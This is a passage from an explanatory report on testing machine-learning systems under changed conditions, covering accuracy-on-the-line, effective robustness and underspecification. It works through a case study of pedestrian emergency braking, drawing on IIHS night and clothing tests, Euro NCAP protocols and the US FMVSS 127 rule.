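The two rankings are nearly opposite. The naive model is the most stable mainly because its accuracy was already low, and it is too inaccurate to use in a car. With five models and one training run per setting, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, and the near-reversal may not hold for other models.

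The disagreement also appears within a single type of error. Navarro and colleagues counted a collision when a predicted path came within 0.25 metres of another road user's actual path. These are the rates for the split that held out the riskiest scenes.

| Model | Familiar scenes | Held-out scenes | Rise | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | 2.2% | 3.2% | 1.0 point | 45% |
| Wayformer | 5.2% | 6.6% | 1.4 points | 27% |

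AutoBot had the fewest collisions before and after the shift, but its collisions rose by a larger proportion than Wayformer's. A buyer who looked only at the relative rise would choose Wayformer, which had twice as many collisions. However, AutoBot's predicted positions on the held-out scenes were off by 3.6 metres on average, compared with 0.9 metres for Wayformer. The right choice depends on which error matters in use, so the acceptance rule should specify that error in advance.

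A small invented example shows when each measure is useful. Suppose that a use requires 80% accuracy under a certain shift.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 95% | 82% |
| Shifted score | 84% | 79% |
| Drop | 11 points | 3 points |
| Drop as a share of the ordinary score | 11.6% | 3.7% |
| Shifted error divided by ordinary error | 3.2 | 1.2 |

System B looks more robust by every measure of decline, but only System A meets the requirement. Evaluators should therefore use the shifted score to judge whether a system is acceptable under the tested conditions.

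The decline matters for estimating the safety margin. If accuracy falls in a straight line as the shift gets more severe, System A stays above 80% until the shift is about 1.4 times as severe as in the test. System B drops below 80% at two-thirds of the tested severity. If the use required only 75%, both systems would pass, and B would have the larger margin, at about 2.3 times the tested severity compared with 1.8 for A. Accuracy seldom falls in a straight line, so the assessor should measure it at several severities.

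### Common errors

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions in ImageNet-C, because the test would then overestimate how well a network handles new ones. They mention earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types. They supply four extra corruptions, separate from the main test, for developers who want to tune their systems. An assessor should therefore report results for shifts used in training separately from results for new ones.

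An average score can hide a failure under one condition. Suppose a system scores 94% under 11 conditions and 50% under the twelfth. Its average is 90.3%, which passes a 90% requirement, but if the twelfth condition makes up 30% of actual use, accuracy in use is only 80.8%. SqueezeNet, a small network, had an average corruption error on ImageNet-C that was 104% of AlexNet's, but 134% of AlexNet's on images with heavy JPEG compression. Requiring a minimum score for every condition prevents a high average from compensating for one bad result.

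Altering a test item can accidentally change its right answer. A rewording can change what a question means, and a darkened X-ray may no longer show the disease at all. If 3% of the altered items have wrong answers in the key, a perfect system will appear to lose three points. Zhang and colleagues had a second group of people solve every new problem without seeing the intended answer, and discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Only 1,419 of the 2,108 problems passed. For simulated damage to images, the assessor can ask experts to label a sample of the altered images and remove any severity level at which they can no longer do so.

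Some changes to a test question should change the right answer. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of models that handle images and text, describes tests that swap the colours of objects or edit the numbers in a chart, after which models often keep their old answer. An assessor who measures robustness only by how often the answer stays the same would give such a model a high score. The test should therefore include some small changes that alter the right answer, and the answer key should include the new answers.

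## Estimating shifted performance from the ordinary score

Testing a system under changed conditions takes time, new data and access to the system. If the ordinary score predicted the shifted one, an assessor could skip some of that work and calculate how far above the pass mark a system must score to stay good enough when conditions change. Such predictions are quite accurate for many image classifiers trained in the usual way, but they fail badly for some shifts. They may also be too optimistic for systems that developers have compressed or tuned until they just pass.

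### A straight line between the two scores

To study the relation, Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line*, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to modern neural networks. They tested each model on ordinary and shifted data and plotted one score against the other. For several shifts, the points lay close to a straight line after a probit transformation of both scores:

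Φ⁻¹(shifted score) = slope × Φ⁻¹(ordinary score) + offset.

Φ is defined as in earlier formulas. The transformation turns a score of 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. It stretches the scale near 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. In the table, R² is the share of variation in the transformed shifted scores that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test | R² | Models |
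|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new collection of similar photographs | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | The photographs that Recht and colleagues collected | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |
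| CIFAR-10 | Simulated Gaussian noise | 0.44 | – |

Changing a network's size, training settings or amount of training data moved it along the line relating ordinary and shifted scores, but not off it. Networks tested after every pass through the CIFAR-10 data also stayed on the line, so stopping training early had the same effect. A model whose training stopped at a target score should therefore do about as well under these shifts as any other model with the same ordinary score. Training it further should raise both scores as long as the ordinary score is still improving.

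The clearest exception is the tumour test from the previous section. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of when a line appears. Suppose that inputs with the answer +1 cluster around a point μ and inputs with the answer −1 around −μ, both with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ of length 1 then has an accuracy of Φ(θ·μ/σ). Let the shift move the centre from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and change the spread to γσ. Substituting these into the formula for accuracy gives

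Φ⁻¹(shifted score) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary score) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ).

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed θ, so the last term is close to zero, which leaves a line with slope α/γ. This result requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to what the classifier learned. If the classifier depends on a pattern that the shift removes, the last term can be large, and two classifiers with the same ordinary score can have very different scores under the shift. The theory covers only this simple setting and produces no offset, so it does not explain every line in the table.

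### Converting one score into the other

For example, suppose the slope is 1 and the offset is −0.4. An ordinary score of 90% is 1.28 on the probit scale. Subtracting 0.4 gives 0.88, so the predicted shifted score is Φ(0.88), or about 81%. This offset is realistic for a shift like the one to the new ImageNet photographs, where ResNet-152's score fell by 11 points, or 0.34 on the probit scale.

An assessor who needs a certain shifted score can turn the formula round:

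ordinary score needed = Φ((Φ⁻¹(required shifted score) − offset)/slope).

To score 90% under the shift, a system needs an ordinary score of Φ(1.28 + 0.4), or about 95.4%. If the pass mark on the ordinary test is 90%, the system must score 5.4 points above it, so one that only just passes would have to cut its ordinary error rate by more than half, from 10% to about 4.6%. With a slope of 0.8 and the same offset, the required ordinary score rises to 98.2%.

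### Effective robustness

A system can also do better or worse than the line predicts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call the difference effective robustness:

effective robustness = shifted score − shifted score that the line predicts from the ordinary score.

They give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The illustrative line above predicts shifted scores of 67.1% and 81.1%. The first model therefore has an effective robustness of +7.9 points and the second −5.1 points, although the second has the higher shifted score.

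Taori and colleagues measured this for 204 ImageNet models. They fitted the line only to the 78 standard models, which had no special treatment for robustness. On newly collected images, most techniques meant to improve robustness gave no clear gain over the line. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions were some trained on much larger datasets, and the largest gain the team highlighted was 2.1 points. Extra data did not always help, and one network trained on 300 million images from Google was 0.23 points below the line.

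Effective robustness is a poor basis for accepting a system because a model can gain it by getting worse. On a test of neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but adversarial training lowered the shifted scores of the ResNet-50 versions by 8.5 points on average. Miller and colleagues describe an even simpler way to raise effective robustness, which is to replace some of a model's answers with random guesses. Suppose a ten-class model scores 95% on ordinary data and 89.3% under shift, exactly on the illustrative line. If it guesses half the time, the scores fall to 52.5% and 49.7%. The line predicts a shifted score of 36.8% for this weaker model, so its effective robustness rises from zero to almost 13 points.

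### Fitting a line and judging its uncertainty

To fit a line, an assessor needs a set of reference models for the same task and two labelled test sets, one ordinary and one shifted. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose reference models trained in ordinary ways on the same data, with ordinary scores both below and above the range of interest.
2. Leave out the system under assessment, so that it cannot pull the line towards itself.
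3. Run every reference model on both test sets and apply the probit transformation.
4. Plot the points, and stop if they do not follow a line.
5. Fit the line by least squares and calculate a prediction interval for the system's ordinary score.

The 95% prediction interval on the probit scale is the predicted value plus or minus

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²).

Here n is the number of reference models, s is their typical distance from the line, x₀ is the system's transformed ordinary score, xᵢ are the reference models' transformed ordinary scores, and x̄ is the average of the xᵢ. The factor t is about 2 unless there are very few reference models. The last term grows when the system's score is far from the reference models' scores.

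Suppose that 20 reference models have ordinary scores mostly between 76% and 90%, and that s is 0.1. For a system with an ordinary score of 95.4%, the predicted shifted score is 90%, with an interval from about 85% to 94%. With 100 similar models, the interval is still 86% to 93%, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between individual models. Even if the assessor knew the line exactly, a system would need an ordinary score of 96.8% for the assessor to be 95% sure that it would reach 90% under the shift.

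Taori and colleagues drew a 95% band around their line by refitting it to 1,000 random resamples of the models. The band shows the uncertainty in the line's position. It is narrower than the interval for a single new model's score, so an assessor should not use it to predict how one system will score.

Extending a line beyond the reference models can also give wrong estimates. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models with lower ordinary scores than ResNet-50 performed close to chance on it, but above that point ImageNet-A scores rose steeply with the ordinary score. A line fitted to the weaker models would have badly underestimated the stronger ones.

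An assessor who has labelled shifted data can usually run the system on them directly, which is better than predicting the result. The line is more useful for setting a target early in development, before the final system exists. It can also help with a similar shift for which there are no data, since Miller and colleagues found that lines often hold for a family of related shifts, though the slope and offset may differ.

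If the shifted inputs have no labels, the assessor can measure agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, as *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) does. When agreement and accuracy follow lines with nearly the same slope and offset, the assessor can use the agreement line in place of the accuracy line. This method has the same weaknesses as the accuracy line.

### Models with equal ordinary scores can differ under shift

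A training recipe is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long people stay infectious. A β of 0.30 per day with a D of 5 days gives growth of 0.10 per day, and so does a β of 0.15 with a D of 20 days. Both fit the early data equally well, but about 6% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 30% in the second.

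D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image classifiers by training 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned a larger model, BiT, 30 times with different seeds and starting values. They tested all the models on the most severe level of several ImageNet-C corruptions and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

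| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The scores of ResNet-50 networks were spread more than 20 times as widely on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the scores on pixelated images are normally distributed, the best and worst of 50 such networks would typically be about 11 points apart. Neither a network's ordinary score nor its scores on other corruptions gave much indication of how well it would do on a particular corruption.

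A line can still fit the data well despite these results, because R² measures fit across models whose scores may differ by tens of points, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with almost the same score. The spread on pixelated images is about 0.09 on the probit scale, close to the s of 0.1 in the example above. With that much scatter, we can still use a line to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to choose between two models that both just pass. The scatter was much smaller on ObjectNet, so how much it limits these comparisons depends on the shift.

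The same experiment on other systems gave similar results, with varying strength:

- **Eye disease.** Ten models that differed only in their random starting values for fine-tuning varied more on a camera type absent from training than on the standard test. With 287 images from the new camera, chance alone is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007).
- **Skin conditions.** Accuracy on some skin types varied between ten similar models, but only one of the four types tested showed more variation than sampling error would readily explain.
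- **Pronouns.** A hundred versions of the language model BERT identified what a pronoun referred to with 96.0–96.5% accuracy. The correlation between their gender bias about occupations and US employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.
- **Genetic risk scores.** Among 1,000 simple models that predicted eye pressure, performance on British participants had a correlation of only 0.135 with performance on non-British ones.

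An assessor who tests one model should not assume that the result applies to a retrained version, even if both have the same ordinary score.

### When a clean line is misleading

A good fit may also mean that the shifted test leaves out the most dangerous kind of change. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (Stanford HAI, 2025) describes software that looks for collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. If 80% of them did, software that looked only for tubes would find 80% of the cases in the test but none among undiagnosed patients. Learning to spot tubes better would raise the ordinary score without helping these patients.

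In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived conditions under which a shifted test reveals that a model depends on a spurious correlation. When these conditions hold, models' ordinary and shifted scores no longer rise together. In most of the leading benchmarks they audited, the scores still did. They call these benchmarks misspecified, because people use them to measure robustness to spurious correlations even though their shifts contain no harmful ones.

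This criticism concerns what a benchmark can show about spurious correlations. A line fitted to newly collected photographs can still predict scores on more photographs of that kind. The absence of a line does not prove that a test contains a harmful spurious correlation, since random noise can also weaken the relation between ordinary and shifted scores. An assessor should check whether the pattern the system might depend on, such as the chest tube, changes between the ordinary and shifted sets. If it does not, high scores on both sets do not rule out that dependence.

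The average score on a shifted test set can hide groups of items on which models with higher ordinary scores do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used shifted sets for such groups and found some that made up more than half of the set. A search like this can also find chance patterns, so an assessor who tries it should confirm the result on models not used in the search.

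The relation between ordinary and shifted scores can also be negative. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases in which a high shifted score required giving up some ordinary performance. In such cases, a developer who keeps only the model with the best ordinary score will discard the one that works best under shift.

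Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified one reason that higher ordinary scores can go with lower shifted scores. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the type of building or land use was correlated with the region, a correlation that did not hold in the shifted test. In one version of the data, they also corrupted each label with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that had memorised all the corrupted labels, those with higher ordinary scores had lower shifted scores. The relation was positive without label noise, and positive but weaker when networks trained on the noisy labels did not memorise them all, for instance because training stopped early.

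A network can memorise a wrong label only by using details that have nothing to do with the right answer. Each detail may have little influence, but the effects add up. Suppose a linear classifier gives an item a score of +1, where any positive score is correct. It also gives a weight of 0.1 to each of several irrelevant features, and the shift changes each feature by −0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier then gets the item wrong about 6% of the time with ten such features and about 94% with 40. More training data can make this worse, because the same rate of wrong labels means more of them to memorise. Half the labels being wrong is an extreme amount of noise, but the result is another reason to check the shifted score when training for extra headroom.

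### Evidence from language models

Recent tests on language models do not provide a general line for estimating shifted performance from the ordinary score. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models' accuracy with how often they gave the same answer to paraphrased questions. The correlation was 0.79 among larger models and −0.51 among smaller ones. Consistent answers can still be wrong, so the negative correlation does not show that the more accurate small models got fewer paraphrased questions right.

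The size of the drop also depends heavily on the task and the shift. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports accuracy on five tasks, each with two shifts. The last column gives the offset each result implies if the slope is 1.

| Task | Change | Ordinary score | Shifted score | Implied offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | New currency format | 96% | 91% | −0.41 |
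| Prices | Typing errors | 96% | 80% | −0.91 |
| Completing sentences | New language | 98% | 83% | −1.10 |
| Completing sentences | Rephrased templates | 98% | 71% | −1.50 |
| Multiple-choice exam | New symbols for the options | 65% | 60% | −0.13 |
| Multiple-choice exam | Added distractor | 65% | 55% | −0.26 |

An assessor who applied the offset from the currency test to rephrased sentences would predict a score of about 95%, but the actual score was 71%. An offset measured for one change therefore does not reliably predict the effect of another. Each shift may still have its own line relating ordinary scores to shifted scores, but finding it would take results from many models.

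*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) proposes a way to check whether success under one shift predicts success under another. The method scores a model at several points during fine-tuning, on ordinary data and on several shifted sets. It then removes the part of each shifted score that the ordinary score predicts, and correlates the remainders between shifts. If versions of the model that do better than predicted on questions with typing errors also tend to do better than predicted on questions in another language, some robustness carries over between those shifts. If the correlation is near zero, each shift needs its own test.

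### Systems pushed to the pass mark

Differences in how developers built the models explain part of the conflict between the studies. Miller and colleagues limit their main conjecture to models trained to minimise average error on the original training data. They found that early stopping leaves a model on the line relating ordinary to shifted performance. If a developer instead compresses a model or tunes it to the test, the ordinary score may overstate how well the system copes with a shift.

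Tuning to the test produces this effect. In an earlier example, a developer tried ten equally good versions, each with a true accuracy of 88%, and the best one scored 90.2% on average. The illustrative line predicts a shifted score of 81.4% from the reported 90.2%, but 78.1% from the true 88%. The system would therefore appear 3.3 points below the line unless the assessor used its score on a fresh ordinary test set.

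The evidence on compression is less direct. *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (Shen, Edalati and colleagues, 2024) found compressed networks less robust than their originals. Pruned networks did worse than small ones trained to imitate a larger network, and quantised networks did best. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) also found that heavy pruning makes networks more sensitive to shift, in line with Liebenwein and colleagues' results. In *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022), quantisation changed a digit classifier's accuracy by 0.04 points on ordinary images and by 0.78 points in simulated fog. But the quantised model was more accurate than its original in 86 of the study's 292 cases.

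These studies compare a compressed model with its original. If compression has also lowered ordinary accuracy, the model should do worse under shift anyway, so a lower shifted score does not by itself put it below the line. The claim that the line describes models built in ordinary ways, and that heavily compressed models tend to fall below it, is therefore an inference, not an established result. Liebenwein and colleagues' finding that pruning can widen the gap between ordinary and shifted error supports the inference. However, the wide network that lost almost nothing under corruption and the good results for moderate quantisation suggest that the inference will not hold for every system.

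A direct test would use one shift with a well-established line, such as the move to newly collected ImageNet photographs, and a harsher one, such as blur. Researchers would train ordinary networks of many sizes and fit a line to those networks alone. They would then prune and quantise larger networks until their ordinary scores matched those of the smaller ordinary networks, and calculate each compressed network's effective robustness. If the scatter is 0.1 on the probit scale, shifted scores near 81% vary by about 2.7 points between models. Testing twenty compressed networks from separately trained originals would reduce the uncertainty in their average to about 0.6 points, plus the uncertainty in the line. That is precise enough to detect a shortfall of two points.

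If the average were close to zero, assessors could use the line for compressed systems too. With a shortfall of two points, a compressed system would need an ordinary score of 96.4%, rather than 95.4%, to score 90% under the illustrative shift. Until someone does this experiment, an assessor should measure a compressed system's shifted score directly and use the line only for planning.

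## Worked case: pedestrian braking outside its test conditions

Many new cars brake by themselves when someone steps into the road. US testers first rated these systems in daylight. Crash records later showed that cars with them had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but no fewer on unlit roads at night. In subsequent track tests, some cars also failed to brake for a pedestrian in reflective clothing.

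### How the systems work and how IIHS first rated them

A typical system has one or two cameras near the rear-view mirror and a radar sensor in the front grille, though some cars use only cameras or only radar. Software classifies the objects ahead as people, cyclists or animals, predicts their paths and calculates how fast the car is approaching them. If a collision is imminent, the system usually warns the driver and can apply the brakes.

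The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit organisation funded by US car insurers, began rating these systems in 2019. IIHS's *New ratings address pedestrian crashes* (2019) describes three scenarios:

- An adult dummy crosses the road, with the car at 12 or 25 mph.
- A child dummy runs out from behind two parked vehicles, with the car at 12 or 25 mph.
- An adult dummy walks along the edge of the lane with its back to the car, which approaches at 25 or 37 mph.

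The testers ran each test five times on dry pavement. Both dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers in the standard test. Cars were scored mainly on how much they slowed and could earn a basic, advanced or superior rating. Nine of the first 11 small SUVs were rated advanced or superior. The Honda CR-V and Subaru Forester earned superior ratings, and the Mazda CX-5 earned an advanced one.

A system has very little time to react in these tests. In the adult crossing test at 25 mph (40 km/h), the dummy enters the lane when the car is about 13.7 metres away. If the car starts braking t seconds later, it hits the dummy at a speed of

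√(v² − 2a(D − vt)),

where v is its initial speed, a its deceleration and D the distance. With hard braking of 9 metres per second squared, the car just stops in time if t is 0.6 seconds. If t is 0.9 seconds, it hits the dummy at about 17 mph. A change in conditions that delays recognition by a third of a second can therefore turn a full pass into a serious collision.

The ratings helped spread the technology. In 2019, IIHS began requiring an advanced or superior rating for its main safety awards. That year, three in five of the vehicles it tested offered pedestrian braking. Two years later, nearly nine in ten did, and almost half of the systems tested earned a superior rating.

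### What the crash records showed

In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, Cicchino (2022) compared cars of the same model with and without pedestrian braking, using models on which it was optional. She used nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes of cars from model years 2017 to 2020, according to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022). After adjusting for headlight quality, drivers' age and gender, and other factors, she found that cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes per insured year, and 30% fewer that caused injury.

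People who pay for a safety option may still drive less than others, or more carefully. A second method partly deals with this by comparing pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the system cannot affect. If cars with the system had 60 pedestrian crashes and 100 of the other type, while cars without it had 90 and 100, the system would appear to cut the odds of a pedestrian crash by a third.

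For nearly 650 crashes, Cicchino also knew the lighting, the speed limit and whether the car was turning. The last column of the table below compares these conditions with those in IIHS's original test.

| Condition | Reduction in the odds of a pedestrian crash | In the original test? |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% | Yes |
| Dawn, dusk or night with artificial lighting | 33% | No |
| Night without lighting | None | No |
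| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% | Yes |
| Speed limit of 30–35 mph | 34% | Partly |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | None | No |
| Car turning | None | No |

The system made no difference in three conditions, none of which were in the original test. But the test also left out lit roads at night, where the benefit was as large as in daylight. A condition missing from a test is therefore a reason to check how the system performs there, but does not show that it will fail. The ratings also cannot explain the whole pattern, because many of these cars went on sale before IIHS gave manufacturers its test protocol in autumn 2018.

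The finding for unlit roads comes from only part of the 650 crashes, so the study could have missed a small benefit. Unlit roads may also tend to have higher speed limits, which would make the effects of darkness and speed hard to separate.

The overall figure of 27% gives too favourable a picture of how many deaths the systems prevent. In 2020, unlit roads at night accounted for about 14% of US pedestrian crashes but 36% of fatal ones. If a system prevents a third of crashes elsewhere and none on those roads, it prevents about 29% of all crashes and 21% of fatal ones. (This assumes that it works equally well against fatal crashes elsewhere.)

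### Night tests and later ratings

To prepare a night rating, IIHS ran its standard test in full darkness on eight small SUVs, with high beams and then with low beams. Seven used a camera, with or without radar. Their performance generally fell enough to lower a car's rating on the daylight scoring system from superior to advanced with high beams, and to basic with low beams. The CR-V and the Volvo XC40 did worst with low beams, although both model lines had earned superior ratings in daylight and both cars had good headlights.

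The eighth car, a Volkswagen Taos, used only radar and did about as well in the dark as in daylight, but its daylight result was the worst of the eight. A small drop when conditions changed did not make it the best choice, which was also true of the naive traffic model in Navarro and colleagues' comparison. The two best cars in the dark combined a camera with radar, but so did the two worst with low beams, so buyers could not have judged the systems by their sensors.

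IIHS planned to publish its first night ratings later in 2022 and rated day and night separately until 2024. Its ratings now emphasise performance at night. Its scenario diagrams show the two adult tests in the dark and the child test in daylight.

Some cars have improved. The 2019 Forester was unremarkable in IIHS's trial in the dark, but the 2023 model earned the highest night rating. This fits the idea that manufacturers respond to what a rating measures, although new cameras and software could have arrived without the rating. In tests by AAA, the American motoring organisation, newer systems still failed to detect an adult dummy about 40% of the time after dark, according to Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025).

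### The clothing experiment of January 2025

The standard dummy's dark clothes represent only some of the people a driver might meet at night. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes an experiment with three 2023 models: the CR-V, the CX-5 and the Forester. Each car approached a crossing adult dummy at 25 mph. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

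- a black sweatshirt and trousers
- the same black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, in a pattern like that on road workers' clothing
- a reflective jacket with black trousers
- a white sweatshirt and trousers.

The researchers tested each outfit with no road lighting, with 10 lux at the crossing (lux measures the light falling on a surface) and with the federally recommended 20 lux. The table shows how much the CR-V and CX-5 slowed on average with low beams. A value of 100% means a complete stop before reaching the dummy.

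| Car and lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the CX-5 in 88%. The Forester stopped in time in every run except one, with reflective strips at 10 lux, when it slowed by more than 80%. The researchers used high beams only for the black outfit on the unlit track. With high beams, the CR-V slowed by 40%, the CX-5 by 68% and the Forester by 100%.

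The strips help human drivers, who recognise a person from the way the joints move. David Kidd, who led the study, thought the moving strips probably confused the cars' sensors, but IIHS could not establish why the Honda and Mazda systems failed. It also did not test the orange or yellow garments that road workers usually wear. AAA's tests give the finding some support, because high-visibility clothing also made detection less likely in some cases there. An assessor should not assume that making a person easier for humans to see also makes them easier for software to recognise.

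### Did the higher-rated car have a larger margin?

IIHS rated the 2023 Forester "superior" at night and the CR-V "advanced", one level lower. It had not given the CX-5 a night rating. The Forester then performed far better with pedestrians in unfamiliar clothing, as we would expect if a higher score meant a larger safety margin.

Two rated cars are very weak evidence for this. If ratings had nothing to do with margin, the higher-rated car would still do better half the time. The cars may also have differed in equipment. In the 2022 trial, the Forester used only cameras, while the CR-V used a camera and radar. IIHS also did not show that Honda, or any other manufacturer, had tuned its system to the minimum needed for a rating. Researchers would need to collect test scores from many cars and compare those with similar sensors to separate the effect of headroom from that of design.

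The ratings are also coarse. A superior rating does not show whether a car barely qualified or qualified easily, and a car can earn an advanced rating despite failing completely in some conditions. With low beams on the unlit track, the 2023 CR-V did not slow at all for a dummy in black, even though that outfit closely resembles the standard one. A buyer who needs the car to brake in those conditions should ask for that result separately.

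More light did not always improve braking either. When the dummy wore white, the CR-V slowed by 95% at 10 lux but by only 62% at 20 lux. The CX-5 also slowed slightly less for white clothing as the light increased. Testing only the darkest and brightest levels would have missed the CR-V's best result.

Some of these changes may be due to chance. The Forester slowed by an average of 82% with reflective strips at 10 lux, and by more than 80% in the one run that ended in a collision. Even one complete stop at the same settings would have raised the average above 90%, so the 82% apparently comes from a single run. If the other cars also had few runs at each setting, the CR-V's drop from 95% to 62% could be ordinary variation. The failure with reflective strips is more convincing because both of those cars averaged zero at all three lighting levels.

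The effect of clothing also depended on the lighting. For a dummy in black, raising the light from none to 20 lux improved the CX-5's speed reduction by 54 percentage points. On the unlit track, changing from black clothes to the reflective jacket improved it by 23 points. With the jacket at 20 lux, the car slowed by 62%, less than it did for black clothes in the same light. If the two effects had added up, it would have stopped completely.

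A highway agency choosing vans should therefore test them at night with the clothing and lighting its crews use. Completing 29 independent runs without a collision would show with 95% confidence, by the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, that the collision rate under those conditions is below 10%. The Forester's results are encouraging, but they come from a single speed and one direction of movement, so they do not show how the car would handle a faster approach or a turn.

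### Euro NCAP's varied conditions

Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, now varies the conditions around its standard scenarios. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) divides each scenario into a grid. For a crossing pedestrian, the cells combine car speeds from 10 to 60 km/h with different points of impact across the front of the car. The manufacturer predicts the result in every cell, and the laboratory checks a random selection. For each pedestrian scenario, it runs three checks in the standard range and two in an extended range, which changes the speed or impact point.

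The scenarios include turning cars and night tests, two of the conditions in which Cicchino found no benefit. In one night scenario, a pedestrian walks along an unlit road. The protocol assesses braking in that scenario only up to 60 km/h. Between 60 and 80 km/h, it assesses only the warning to the driver.

The protocol also adds changes that it calls robustness layers. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes some of them in detail. For example, the dummy may start 3 metres from the impact point instead of 4, or cross near a dark parked SUV, a litter bin or a row of bollards. In a night version, a stopped car in the next lane shines its headlights towards the test car.

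For each scenario, the laboratory tests one layer, which Euro NCAP picks at random from those that change how the driver or the target moves. For layers that affect what the sensors detect, the manufacturer submits data from real driving. Euro NCAP may order a track test for some of these layers, including headlight glare and clutter, but its rules include no such test for rain, fog, low sun or the target's appearance (colour and accessories).

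Reflective clothing would presumably count as a change of appearance, so this programme could miss the failure that IIHS found. Data from real driving might reveal it, but only if they include enough people in such clothing and the manufacturer reports results for them separately. Manufacturers also have little incentive to claim the robustness layers, which account for 2 of the 20 points for pedestrians and cyclists.

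### The US braking rule

In May 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued FMVSS 127, a safety standard that would require pedestrian braking on new cars and light trucks. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that vehicles must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at speeds up to 45 mph. Carrier Management (2024) reports that IIHS had asked for the darkness requirement because of its own research. Most manufacturers had until September 2029 to comply.

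NHTSA described the technology in 2024 as "mature enough" to require in all new cars and light trucks. The carmakers' trade group sued in January 2025, arguing that the standard was practically impossible to meet with available technology, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The court has put the case on hold.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. The test results show that current cars do not reliably meet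 the standard, but not how long manufacturers need to fix the problem.

NHTSA is also asking for data on how often these systems brake when nothing is in the way. A manufacturer can make a system detect more pedestrians by letting it act on weaker evidence, but the car may then brake more often for shadows or signs and be hit from behind. An assessor should therefore measure unnecessary braking under the same changes in lighting and clothing. The public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change.

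## Judging language models against safety thresholds

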